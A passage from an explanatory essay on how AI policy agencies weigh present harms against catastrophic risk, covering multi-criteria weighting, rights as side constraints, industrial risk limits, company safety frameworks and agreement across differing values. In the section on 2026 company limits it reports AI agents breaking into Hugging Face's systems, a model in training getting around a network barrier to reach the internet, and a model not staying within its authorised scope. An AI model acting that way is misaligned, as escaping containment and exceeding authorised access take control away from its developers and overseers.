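The agency can already reject PLEDGE, the dominated option, because MIXED will have a higher total under any weights. In the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, a more general British manual, analysts check for dominated options before they set weights. They have to compare the options in pairs, because a dominated option may not be worst on every criterion, and PLEDGE isn't worst on any. The result also depends on the list of criteria. If the agency had publicly promised to adopt PLEDGE,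 Ross would want to add a fourth criterion for keeping the promise, and MIXED would no longer beat PLEDGE on every criterion.

To set the weights, participants compare *swings*. A swing is the move from the worst option to the best on one criterion. The agency would ask whether it matters most to prevent 200,000 refusals, prevent 300 deaths or cut p by 10%. Suppose the participants choose the cut in p and give it a provisional weight of 100, then give the other two swings 50 each because they think each matters half as much. As shares of the total, the weights are 50% for the cut in p and 25% for each of the others. MIXED then scores 68 (25% of 65, plus 25% of 67, plus 50% of 70), and the other three packages score 50 each.

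A criterion's weight should depend on how much the options differ on it and how much that difference matters, so it doesn't work to ask how important the criterion is in general. The British government gives the example of buying a family car. Safety is very important, but if all the cars are about equally safe, it should get little weight. Similarly, avoiding a catastrophe is far more important than avoiding a wrongful refusal, but no package is certain to avoid a catastrophe, and CATASTROPHE would only reduce a small probability by a tenth.

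Weights that ignore the ranges can also give absurd results. Suppose the agency puts 30% on the cut in p and 35% on each of the other criteria. PRESENT wins with 70 points, against 67 for MIXED. Then someone proposes a fifth package, which prevents 300,000 refusals and does nothing else. The refusals scale now runs up to 300,000, so on that criterion PRESENT falls from 100 to 67 and MIXED from 65 to 43. If the agency keeps its old weights, MIXED now beats PRESENT by 59.5 to 58.3, even though the new package scores only 35 and was never close to winning. Swing weights prevent this reversal. The swing on refusals is now 50% larger, so its weight should rise by 50% relative to the others, which keeps PRESENT ahead.

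The swing on p is also hard to weight, because a tenth of p could be 100 expected deaths or 10,000. Weights of 50% on the cut in p and 25% each on refusals and deaths treat 200,000 refusals as equal to 300 deaths, and the cut as equal to 600 deaths. If the agency counts all deaths equally, the weight on the cut is correct only if p is 0.06%. With refusals valued the same way, it should be 94% if p is 1% and 14% if p is 0.01%. Participants who set this weight without discussing p have assumed a value for p without noticing.

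### Varying the weights

Officials finish by changing the weights to see whether the winner changes. If w is the weight on the cut in p, and the rest is divided equally between refusals and deaths, PRESENT scores 100 × (1 − w), CATASTROPHE scores 100 × w, and MIXED scores about 66 + 4w. MIXED therefore wins whenever w is between about 33% and 69%, so people whose preferred values of w all lie in that range can choose MIXED without agreeing on w. Other results change more easily. In the British government's illustration, one option leads another by 85 to 78.5, but falls behind by 82.5 to 83 when the weight on one criterion is raised from 50% to 60% at the expense of two others.

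The economist Amartya Sen suggested ranking one option above another only if it comes out ahead under every weighting that seems acceptable. This often produces a *partial ranking*, which puts some options in order and leaves others unranked. If the acceptable values of w run from 40% to 60%, MIXED beats the other three packages, so the agency can choose it even though it can't rank those three among themselves. If they run from 20% to 60%, MIXED still beats CATASTROPHE and PLEDGE, but the agency can't rank it against PRESENT. If they run from 20% to 80%, the agency can conclude only that MIXED beats PLEDGE. Whether it is irrational to act on a partial ranking is a separate dispute.

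Sen's approach is most useful when disagreement is moderate, and even then someone has to decide which weights are acceptable. An official who favoured PRESENT could keep it from being ruled out by insisting that 20% was a reasonable value of w. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, expect wide disagreement about AI, for example between people who care most about total wellbeing and people who care most about equality. They cite results from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences, showing that decisions with many preferences and criteria have an unambiguously best option only under strong assumptions.

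Adding up weighted scores also has the defect that it can rule out a package under every set of weights, even when no rival dominates it. Suppose that PRESENT and CATASTROPHE are the only rivals and that MIXED is less effective than before. It prevents 90,000 refusals and 135 deaths and cuts p by 4.5%, which earns it 45 points on each criterion. Neither rival dominates it, since PRESENT does nothing about p and CATASTROPHE does nothing about present harms. But MIXED totals 45 whatever the weights, and one of its rivals always gets at least 50. An official who prefers MIXED because it makes some progress on both kinds of harm therefore cannot find weights that recommend it.

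Someone who defends adding scores could tell her to toss a coin between PRESENT and CATASTROPHE, which would average 50 points on every criterion. She may answer that one kind of harm would then get no attention, which is what she wanted to avoid. Analysts can respect her view by letting the first points on a criterion count for more than later ones. The British government mentions more sophisticated scoring of this kind. If the agency took the square root of each score, with 100 points counted as 1, then 0.45 would become 0.67, and the weaker MIXED would win for any w between about 33% and 67%. The agency would then have to defend the square roots as well as its weights.

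### Two opposite objections

A supporter of a master metric could object that the agency has built one without admitting it. Weights of 50%, 25% and 25% imply that 667 refusals are as bad as one death, the sort of exchange rate many pluralists hoped to avoid. The objection is correct for this one decision, because the points are a common unit even if the people who use them think justice and life are separate values.

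Users of MCDA can reply that the rate applies to only one decision and one range. It doesn't imply that preventing another 200,000 refusals would matter as much as preventing the first 200,000, or that a hospital should use the same figure. A score of 68 also has no meaning outside this set of packages, so it can't show whether the $1 billion would do more good if the government spent it on roads, or whether the budget should be ten times larger. Jones used money to answer questions of that kind.

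This is a real difference, but if every office sets new weights for every decision, nothing prevents the waste that occurs when a health regulator and a benefits regulator use inconsistent rates. An agency could limit this waste by working out the rates implied by its past decisions and asking for an explanation when they differ widely. The British government is more cautious and allows MCDA only for narrowing a long list of options. Officials must then compare the shortlisted options using cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis.

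Other critics think that any set of weights suppresses a real conflict between values. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes this argument about AI systems that follow a fixed description of human values. His example is a content moderation system that must balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy. Engineers usually score each aim, weight the scores and add them up. Spizzirri, following Berlin, argues that no correct weights exist. He thinks eliminating the dominated options isn't enough, because the system must still choose one of the rest, and can do so only by using hidden weights, choosing arbitrarily, or asking a human each time.

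Spizzirri moves too quickly from the lack of a common measure to the lack of a complete ranking, since a pluralist who always puts lives first can rank every option without a common measure. *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, by Chang, treats the link between incomparable values and incomparable options as something to investigate. Choosing MIXED also commits the agency to less than Spizzirri suggests, because it implies, at most, that w is between 33% and 69%. Asking a human each time is impractical for a system that moderates millions of posts, but easy for an agency that makes one decision in ten years. Still, if Spizzirri is right that no weights are correct, officials could say that MIXED wins under every weighting that anyone on the panel defended, but not that the analysis has proved it best.

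The suppression may happen before anyone sets a weight. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, describes a project in which community organisations helped to train an image generator to depict inclusive public spaces. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. Participants then compared pairs of images, and the project combined their judgements by majority vote to produce training data. The trained model did better than the original. However, participants often gave neutral judgements, and a method that needs a winner from each pair can't show whether they were torn, unsure or in disagreement with one another.

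"Wrongful refusal" is a similar simplification, because it covers lost jobs, lost benefits and lost medical care. With equal weights on the three criteria, MIXED narrowly beats PRESENT, by 67.2 to 66.7. But if the agency lists the three kinds of refusal separately, gives all five criteria equal weight, and finds that MIXED does 65% as well as PRESENT on each kind, PRESENT wins by 80 to 66, although the packages haven't changed. Swing weights should correct for this, since each kind of refusal has a smaller swing than all three together, but only if participants actually lower the weights. Mushkani accepts simplification when its scope is limited, when its reasons and the known dissent are on record, and when the people affected can appeal or ask for changes. An agency that uses weights could meet all of these conditions.

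### Scoring AI policies in practice

The European Commission used multi-criteria analysis to compare options for a directive on liability for harm caused by AI, which it proposed in 2022 and later withdrew. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules* (2024) criticised the Commission's assessment for exploring too few policy options and abridging its cost-benefit analysis. Even with carefully set weights, officials can only identify the best of the options they compare.

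Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, built a tool that scores AI policies on safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Each score is a weighted sum. Within safety and security, for example, testing and evaluation count for 25% and whistleblower protections for 10%. The tool shows the scores side by side instead of adding them together. They measure how far a policy's text deals with each subject, not whether the policy would work or is desirable.

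The 24 experts interviewed by Carvão and his co-authors said that the weights felt too abstract to criticise as numbers. This may be the problem that swing weights are meant to solve. It is hard to say whether a 25% weight for testing is too high without knowing how much more the best policy on testing would achieve than the worst.

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) uses weights to select policies. It covers three harms from generative AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested measures against each harm, and the 31 against political manipulation can be combined in about two billion ways.

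The researchers scored combinations of measures on three criteria. To estimate harm reduction, they had a language model rewrite short stories about the harm as if the measures were in force. Another model, which they had tuned to imitate the public's ratings, then judged how much less severe and widespread the harm had become. The researchers rated the costs themselves, and ratings from the public showed how much support each measure had. A search program looked for high-scoring combinations under seven sets of weights:

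| Weights on harm reduction, cost and public support | Average number of measures chosen | Average fall in severity, on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1.28 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 11 | 1.76 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 5 | 1.58 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 3 | 1.67 |
| 50%, 0%, 50% | 7 | 1.73 |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 2 | 1.19 |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 2 | 1.42 |

The weights strongly affected how many measures the program chose, but had less effect on the estimated benefit. With all the weight on harm reduction, the program chose 11 measures on average, often including some that the researchers considered unworkable, such as a ban on using AI to misrepresent facts. With half the weight on cost and none on public support, it chose only three measures and kept about 95% of the reduction in severity. Severity here means how severe the harm seems in a story, and nobody has checked these reductions against the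 effects of real policies.

Some of the results also come from choices other than the weights. Barnett and colleagues added up the costs of all the measures in a combination but averaged their public support, so a longer list cost more without gaining support. This probably helps explain why equal weights led to only one or two measures. They put the criteria on the same scale using how much each one varied across 1,000 random combinations. Equal weights therefore treat a typical difference in cost as equal to a typical difference in harm, although no one had judged the two equally important. The researchers propose the combinations as a starting point for deliberation, which is safer than picking the one with the highest score.

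## Rights and risk limits that are not traded off

When an agency adds up weighted scores, a large enough gain on one criterion makes up for any loss on another. Some philosophers, judges and regulators hold that no total, however high, can override certain rights, and that no benefit can justify certain risks. An agency that agrees first rules out every option that crosses a limit, then compares the rest.

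None of the four packages obviously crosses a rights limit, since each only spends money. But suppose the agency could afford both PRESENT and CATASTROPHE if it handed its own benefits claims to a cheap AI system that it knew would wrongly reject 1,000 disabled people. An agency using a master metric would almost certainly go ahead, because it would prevent 200,000 refusals and add only 1,000. The American philosopher Robert Nozick would have objected. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he described rights as *side constraints*, which forbid an agent to wrong people but don't require it to minimise the number of wrongs in the world. A side constraint can therefore forbid the 1,000 refusals even if allowing them would prevent many more.

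Germany's Federal Constitutional Court enforced such a limit in 2006, when it struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane to save people on the ground. The court held that the state may not use innocent passengers as a mere means of saving others, even if they are likely to die soon anyway. Most legal rights are weaker. The European Convention on Human Rights, for example, bans torture without exception but lets governments interfere with privacy when that is necessary and proportionate. Nozick left open whether side constraints give way when the alternative is a "catastrophic moral horror", which is the case that matters for CATASTROPHE.

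### Why some people want limits

A patient may reasonably accept a painful operation because she gets the later benefit herself. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians wrongly apply this reasoning to a whole society, where one person bears the loss and someone else gets the gain. Philosophers call this distinction between people the *separateness of persons*. It explains why the 1,000 disabled claimants still have a complaint even if the total is higher. It helps less in choosing between the packages, because the 10 million possible victims of a catastrophe are separate people too.

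Some philosophers who start from the separateness of persons compare people's claims one at a time. Suppose p is 1% and the victims could be anyone among 8 billion people. CATASTROPHE then lowers each person's chance of dying over ten years by about one in 800,000. Nobody's claim to such a small reduction seems as strong as a sick person's claim to treatment that an AI system has wrongly denied her. Comparing claims this way can therefore favour PRESENT, even though CATASTROPHE would save 10,000 expected lives. Many people would take that number as a reason to add up the claims after all.

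Consent is another reason to limit risk. A developer who launches a superintelligence puts billions of people at risk without asking them, which makes the launch unlike the risky surgery Bostrom compared it to, since a surgeon asks the patient first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists imposing risks and respecting other people's attitudes to risk among the considerations that are hard to fit into a theory of decision. If every risk needed everyone's consent, nobody could drive a car or build a dam. A more workable rule would keep risks to people who haven't agreed to them below some level and give those people a share of the benefits.

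Some harms are also irreversible. An agency can restore a benefit and pay the arrears, but nobody can compensate the victims of an extinction or learn from the mistake. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary safety policy from the maker of the Claude models, recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems won't carry out sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds" of a later global catastrophe. But irreversibility doesn't separate long-run risks from present harms. Nobody can compensate a person who dies after being wrongly refused medical care or, as Bostrom would point out, one who dies waiting for a cure that AI might have found.

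### Limits in European and American law

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, combines bans with duties that call for judgement:

| Part of the Act | Examples | What the law does | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Mass scraping of facial images; emotion recognition at work | Bans them, some with exceptions | Whether an exception applies |
| High-risk systems | AI for hiring, benefits, credit and policing | Requires risk management and human oversight | Which remaining risks are acceptable |
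| General-purpose models with systemic risk | The most capable models, which can do many kinds of task | Requires developers to assess and reduce the risk | How far they must reduce it |

Building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately is banned without exception, so no benefit to the police can justify it. Other bans have exceptions. Police may use live facial recognition in public for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or stopping an imminent terrorist attack. Even then, they must weigh the harm of not using it against the effect on people's rights.

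Most of the wrongful refusals in the example would involve high-risk systems. The supplier of such a system must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, though these duties mostly do not apply yet. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", a phrase that *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) quotes from Article 9(5). The Act doesn't define "acceptable". If a supplier decided that wrongly rejecting one applicant in 1,000 was acceptable, a regulator who disagreed could not settle the matter by citing a figure in the Act.

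For general-purpose models, the Act defines systemic risk by large-scale effects on areas such as public health, safety and fundamental rights. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in 2025, tells developers how they can comply. Companies that sign it must consider at least four risks: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, the company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable, defines risk levels mainly by what a model can do, and leaves a safety margin. It may go ahead with the model only if it judges the risks acceptable under those criteria.

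California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk more precisely, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a specified kind, such as help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, the same year. That version set the thresholds at 100 people and $1 billion, and it prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Later amendments replaced most of the text with provisions modelled on California's.

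These figures define a catastrophe but don't set a maximum acceptable probability for one. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but lets them set their own thresholds. The 300 deaths that PRESENT prevents would probably not count as catastrophic, because they would come from many separate incidents. Legislators who wanted a limit that could not be traded off still had to compare lives with property to set it. If the two triggers are equally serious, one death or serious injury is roughly equivalent to $20 million of damage under California's definition and $10 million under New York's original bill, which matches the value of a statistical life in the example.

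### Numbers from other industries

Regulators of factories and nuclear plants also set limits on probability. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year as intolerable for workers, and one above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. The stricter limit for the public fits the argument from consent, since workers have at least some choice about their jobs and are paid for them.

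In between, the risk must be *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) describes this British principle as a duty to keep reducing a risk until further reduction is disproportionate to the benefits. In practice, British regulators expect a company to pay for a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This is still a trade-off, but it favours safety. Suppose a developer could cut p by a tenth for $1 billion, and a death counts as $10 million. The measure passes an ordinary cost-benefit test if p is at least 0.01%, because it then prevents at least 100 expected deaths. If "grossly disproportionate" means ten times the benefit, the developer has to pay even when p is only 0.001%.

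Limits on individual risk can miss a catastrophe because the risk to each person can be small. Suppose there is a 1% chance over ten years of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people, who could be anyone in the world. Each person's chance of dying in it is about 1 in 800,000 a year, which is far below the British limit for the public and only slightly above the broadly acceptable level. With extinction, each person's risk is as high as the chance of the event itself, because everyone dies. Ord estimates a 10% existential risk from AI this century, or about 1 in 1,000 a year. If the catastrophe killed everyone, each person's risk would be ten times the British limit for the public.

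Regulators therefore also limit *societal risk*, the chance of killing many people at once. Engineers plot the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill at least N people. A limit on this graph is a line that falls as N rises. The British regulator's main reference point is that an accident killing 50 or more people should not happen more than once in 5,000 years. Analysts often extend this point into a line by assuming that an accident ten times as deadly should be ten times as rare. The Netherlands has used a steeper line for industrial sites, where an accident ten times as deadly must be 100 times as rare.

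Extended to 10 million deaths, the British line would allow one such event in a billion years. Even the lowest estimate of p, 0.01% per decade, equals one in 100,000 years, which is 10,000 times too high. The Dutch line would allow one event in 100 quadrillion years. Nobody designed these lines for such events, and they apply to a single site, while p covers every AI system in the world. Still, the calculation shows that AI could pass the individual test and fail the societal one by a factor of thousands. An agency that adopts "the standard of other industries" therefore has to specify which standard it means.

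*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) identifies a further difficulty. In a standard assessment, engineers combine the probability of a harm with its severity, and if there is even a negligible chance that a model will cause an existential catastrophe, the severity appears to be infinite. The paper suggests that the ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable") eases the problem, since whoever is responsible for a risk may deploy the system once the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But no cost is disproportionate to preventing an infinite harm. ALARP can help only after someone has given the catastrophe a finite severity, which people who want absolute limits hoped to avoid.

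### Capability thresholds at AI companies

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), AI companies mostly use *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability that trigger particular safety measures. They seldom state their limits as probabilities. For instance, a company might decide to add protections once a model can significantly help people with basic scientific training to make biological weapons. The company can test for this ability, but nobody can directly measure the chance that someone will use it to kill 10 million people. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* treats both capability thresholds and limits stated as probabilities as ways of deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

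But a capability threshold is only a proxy for a limit on risk. Two equally capable models can carry very different risks if one company guards its model well and another lets anyone download it. A threshold also leaves unstated how much risk the company has decided to accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 4% for setting a risk tolerance, because its framework referred to "severe harm" and "acceptable" risk without defining either. The evaluators pointed out that a company operates with some tolerance whether or not it writes one down. They wanted each company to state the most risk it would accept, ideally as a probability and a severity, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

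Some companies assess a model's *marginal risk*, the amount it adds to the danger from existing systems, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that they do so inconsistently. Marginal risk is the right quantity for some decisions, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But if five companies each release a model that adds 0.03 percentage points to the risk over a decade, together they add 0.15 points and exceed a cap of 0.1%, even though each company can say that its own addition is small.

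### How the companies' limits fared in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* originally worked much like a side constraint. The company could deploy a model only if it was far enough from the capability thresholds or had the required safeguards in place. If Anthropic couldn't implement the safeguards immediately, it had to reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" in the meantime. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced this approach on 24 February 2026. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* explained that, under the new policy, Anthropic would not stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

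Anthropic's reason was that the overall danger depends on every developer. It argued that if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company therefore separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommended for the whole industry. It still promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic loses its lead. Anthropic must also explain in regular reports whether a model's benefits justify its risks, an explicit trade-off that replaces the limit in the earlier policy.

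The argument is serious, but it can justify almost any risk as long as a rival is willing to run it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for admitting the change in advance, but thought it had broken promises that people relied on and made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. As his complaint suggests, Anthropic's reasoning can easily overlook that a limit is valuable partly because other people can plan around it, which they can't do if the company may drop it when circumstances change.

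In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) records that it also revised some of its thresholds during the year. The report states its main conclusions in terms such as "low" and "very unlikely", which a reader can't compare with a numerical cap.

Anthropic said in a 10 November filing that it had met one of its own thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research so much that capabilities improve at double the earlier rate. The filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), based this on what the company expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Meeting the threshold did not oblige the company to stop. Under the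 July version of its policy, it plans measures such as closer monitoring of its internal AI development and much stronger security, but says it can't on its own guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

Anthropic nonetheless paused the general release of new advanced models by the end of November, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that no safety incident prompted the delay and that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. A company can evidently hold back without a binding pledge, but outsiders can't predict when it will.

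OpenAI had a stricter rule on paper. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems with no human involved. The rules then require safeguards during development and a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was the first model at this level. The company released it that month with stronger safeguards, and in October it made GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model at the same level, available to all paying subscribers. The "Critical" level therefore sets conditions for release but does not ban it. Whether that is enough depends on the safeguards, and OpenAI itself decides whether they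 meet the standard.

OpenAI also stopped work after safety failures. In July, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 20 September, a model in training got around a network barrier and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the Wall Street Journal reported had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites Astra as an example of holding a model back when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards. These decisions had commercial costs, so the standards did constrain the company. But the September halt followed a containment failure, which the limits were supposed to prevent.

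Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its safety framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually become full *safety cases*, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, but admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the state's claim that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

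At the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for limits that would bind their rivals too. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, called for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and his plan would let regulators block the training or release of models whose risks they found unacceptable. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, and writes that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero". OpenAI's leaders proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. They say they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026).

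The proposed thresholds could change as safeguards improved, although that statement sounds like an absolute limit. OpenAI would base them partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits. Common rules would address Anthropic's worry about careless rivals only if someone other than the companies could check whether a model had exceeded a threshold.

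### Whether the trade-off comes back

The main philosophical objection to absolute limits also starts from Amodei's point about zero risk. Giving one value *lexical priority* over another means that the smallest gain in the first outweighs any gain in the second, much as the first letter of a word takes priority in a dictionary. In the blog post *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics*, the philosopher Michael Huemer gives Rawls's theory as an example, because Rawls would not let a just state infringe personal liberties, however much wealth this would produce. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) argues that such theories face problems when it is uncertain whether the higher value is at stake.

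Suppose that avoiding a catastrophe has lexical priority over other goals. If any chance of one counts, however small, the agency must ban every AI system that carries such a risk, along with any biology laboratory or power station that does. If a catastrophe counts only when it is sure to happen, the priority never applies, because no catastrophe is certain. The agency therefore has to choose a threshold in between, such as a 0.1% chance per decade. Critics say this brings the trade-off back. Whoever set the threshold decided that the benefits of AI justify a 0.09% risk but not a 0.11% risk, and it is hard to see how they did so without weighing the benefits against the risk.

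An intermediate probability threshold also creates a puzzle about combining risks. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine a skier about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, but he may not intend any harm. Suppose a moral theory absolutely prohibits killing an innocent person, but permits the shot if the chance that he is innocent is below 5%. If there are two such skiers, each with a 4% chance of being innocent, the theory permits each shot. Yet the chance that at least one of them is innocent is almost 8%, so the theory also seems to forbid shooting both.

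Regulators face the same puzzle if they cap the risk of each model separately. If ten companies each apply to release a model with a 0.02% risk, every model passes a 0.1% cap, but together they carry a risk of about 0.2%. The obvious remedy is to cap the total risk, as fisheries regulators cap the total catch. The agency would then approve five models and refuse the sixth, even though the sixth is no more dangerous than the first. This policy is coherent, though it may be unfair to the sixth company, and the agency would need a rule for allocating permits.

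Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, defends absolute duties against the charge that they can't be combined with risk. The difficulty is that if some amount of good outweighs a small risk of violating a duty, a larger amount should apparently outweigh a larger risk. In Barrington's theory, Filtered Maximization, a person assigns outcomes a separate "duty value" and uses it to filter out some acts. An agency could similarly remove every option above the risk cap, whatever its benefits, and then choose the best of the rest.

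This shows that a limit can be consistent, but not where to set it. Defenders of limits can answer that weighing harms against benefits once, in public, is different from weighing them in each case. A legislature considers journey times when it sets a speed limit, but a driver can't escape a fine by proving that her journey was valuable. This arrangement is attractive for AI because the companies that would otherwise do the weighing profit from going ahead. Utilitarians can accept this argument too.

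If the limit rose whenever AI became more profitable, it would only reflect the latest trade-off, and critics would be right. But a legislature can instead base it on, for instance, how much risk people already accept from industries they have not chosen to live beside. It would then be judging what risks people may impose on one another, without considering the profits of a particular model. Some weighing of risk against benefit probably remains, because no society would have accepted even a 1 in 10,000 risk from factories that produced nothing useful.

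A cap of 0.1% per decade does little to help the agency choose among its four packages. If p is 0.05%, every package meets the cap, and the agency has to compare them in some other way. If p is 1%, none does, since even CATASTROPHE leaves a risk of 0.9%. The cap separates the packages only if p is between 0.1% and about 0.11%. At 0.11%, for example, CATASTROPHE brings the risk down to 0.099%, while MIXED leaves it at just over 0.102%.

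If p is 1%, the agency would have to remove nine-tenths of the risk to meet the cap, and none of its packages comes close to that. It would need different powers, such as the authority to refuse licences for the most dangerous models. If no safeguard could reduce the risk enough, it would have to keep those models off the market and give up any cures or growth they might have brought.

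## Agreement and compromise among people with different values

Officials who can't agree on a metric, a set of weights or a limit may still agree on what to do. Suppose two members of the agency's board both vote for MIXED. One counts only deaths and puts p at 0.05%, which makes MIXED the best package. The other has no firm view about p, but thinks a government should do something for both the people AI systems wrong today and the people they might kill later. The board can adopt MIXED without deciding which member is right. If the members want different packages, they can look for a compromise that gives each view some influence.

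### The same policy for different reasons

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein would call the board's vote an *incompletely theorized agreement*. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he argued that people in legal disputes try to agree on a result and a fairly narrow reason for it, without settling fundamental principles. When they disagree about something abstract, they look for agreement on something more specific. For example, judges who disagree about why free speech matters may still agree that a city can't ban a particular march.

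In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), Sunstein also points out that people who write constitutions often agree on abstract phrases, such as "equality under the law", but disagree about what the phrases require in practice.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed specific agreements between researchers who focus on AI's near-term harms and those who focus on long-term ones. They set two conditions. First, the underlying disagreement must be hard to resolve, either because no decisive answer is likely soon or because people lack the time to work through it. Second, the two groups must share a practical problem that can't wait. The disagreement about p certainly meets the first condition. Whether AI policy is urgent is more open to dispute, and Stix and Maas acknowledge that they assume it is.

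They name four areas where the two groups could cooperate: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, international rules on military AI, measures against AI-generated disinformation, and limits on systems that let authorities secretly monitor people or shape their opinions. People in the two groups may support the same measure for different reasons. One researcher may want limits on monitoring and influence systems because companies already use personal data to manipulate their customers, while another may fear that a future government will use these systems to fix its values in place indefinitely.

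Stix and Maas also cite historical cases. A public quarrel between two leading scientists in 2003 helped reduce the debate over nanotechnology to a caricature of two opposing camps, and researchers lost a chance to influence policy. By contrast, scientists who opposed defences against ballistic missiles kept to a few concrete goals in the 1950s and 1960s, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited those defences. These cases illustrate the argument more than they prove it, since Stix and Maas chose only a few and many other things affected the outcomes.

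Stix and Maas admit three dangers. An agreement may be fragile, because nobody has worked out when it would stop applying. If new evidence raised p to 1%, the board member who counts deaths would switch to CATASTROPHE and her colleague would not, and neither may have expected the other's reaction. An early agreement may also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. Finally, people may agree only on a vague principle, such as that developers should act responsibly. Stix and Maas regard this as the worst outcome, since it hides the disagreement without producing a policy. They advise people to agree on concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

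### Incident reports, audits and whistleblowers

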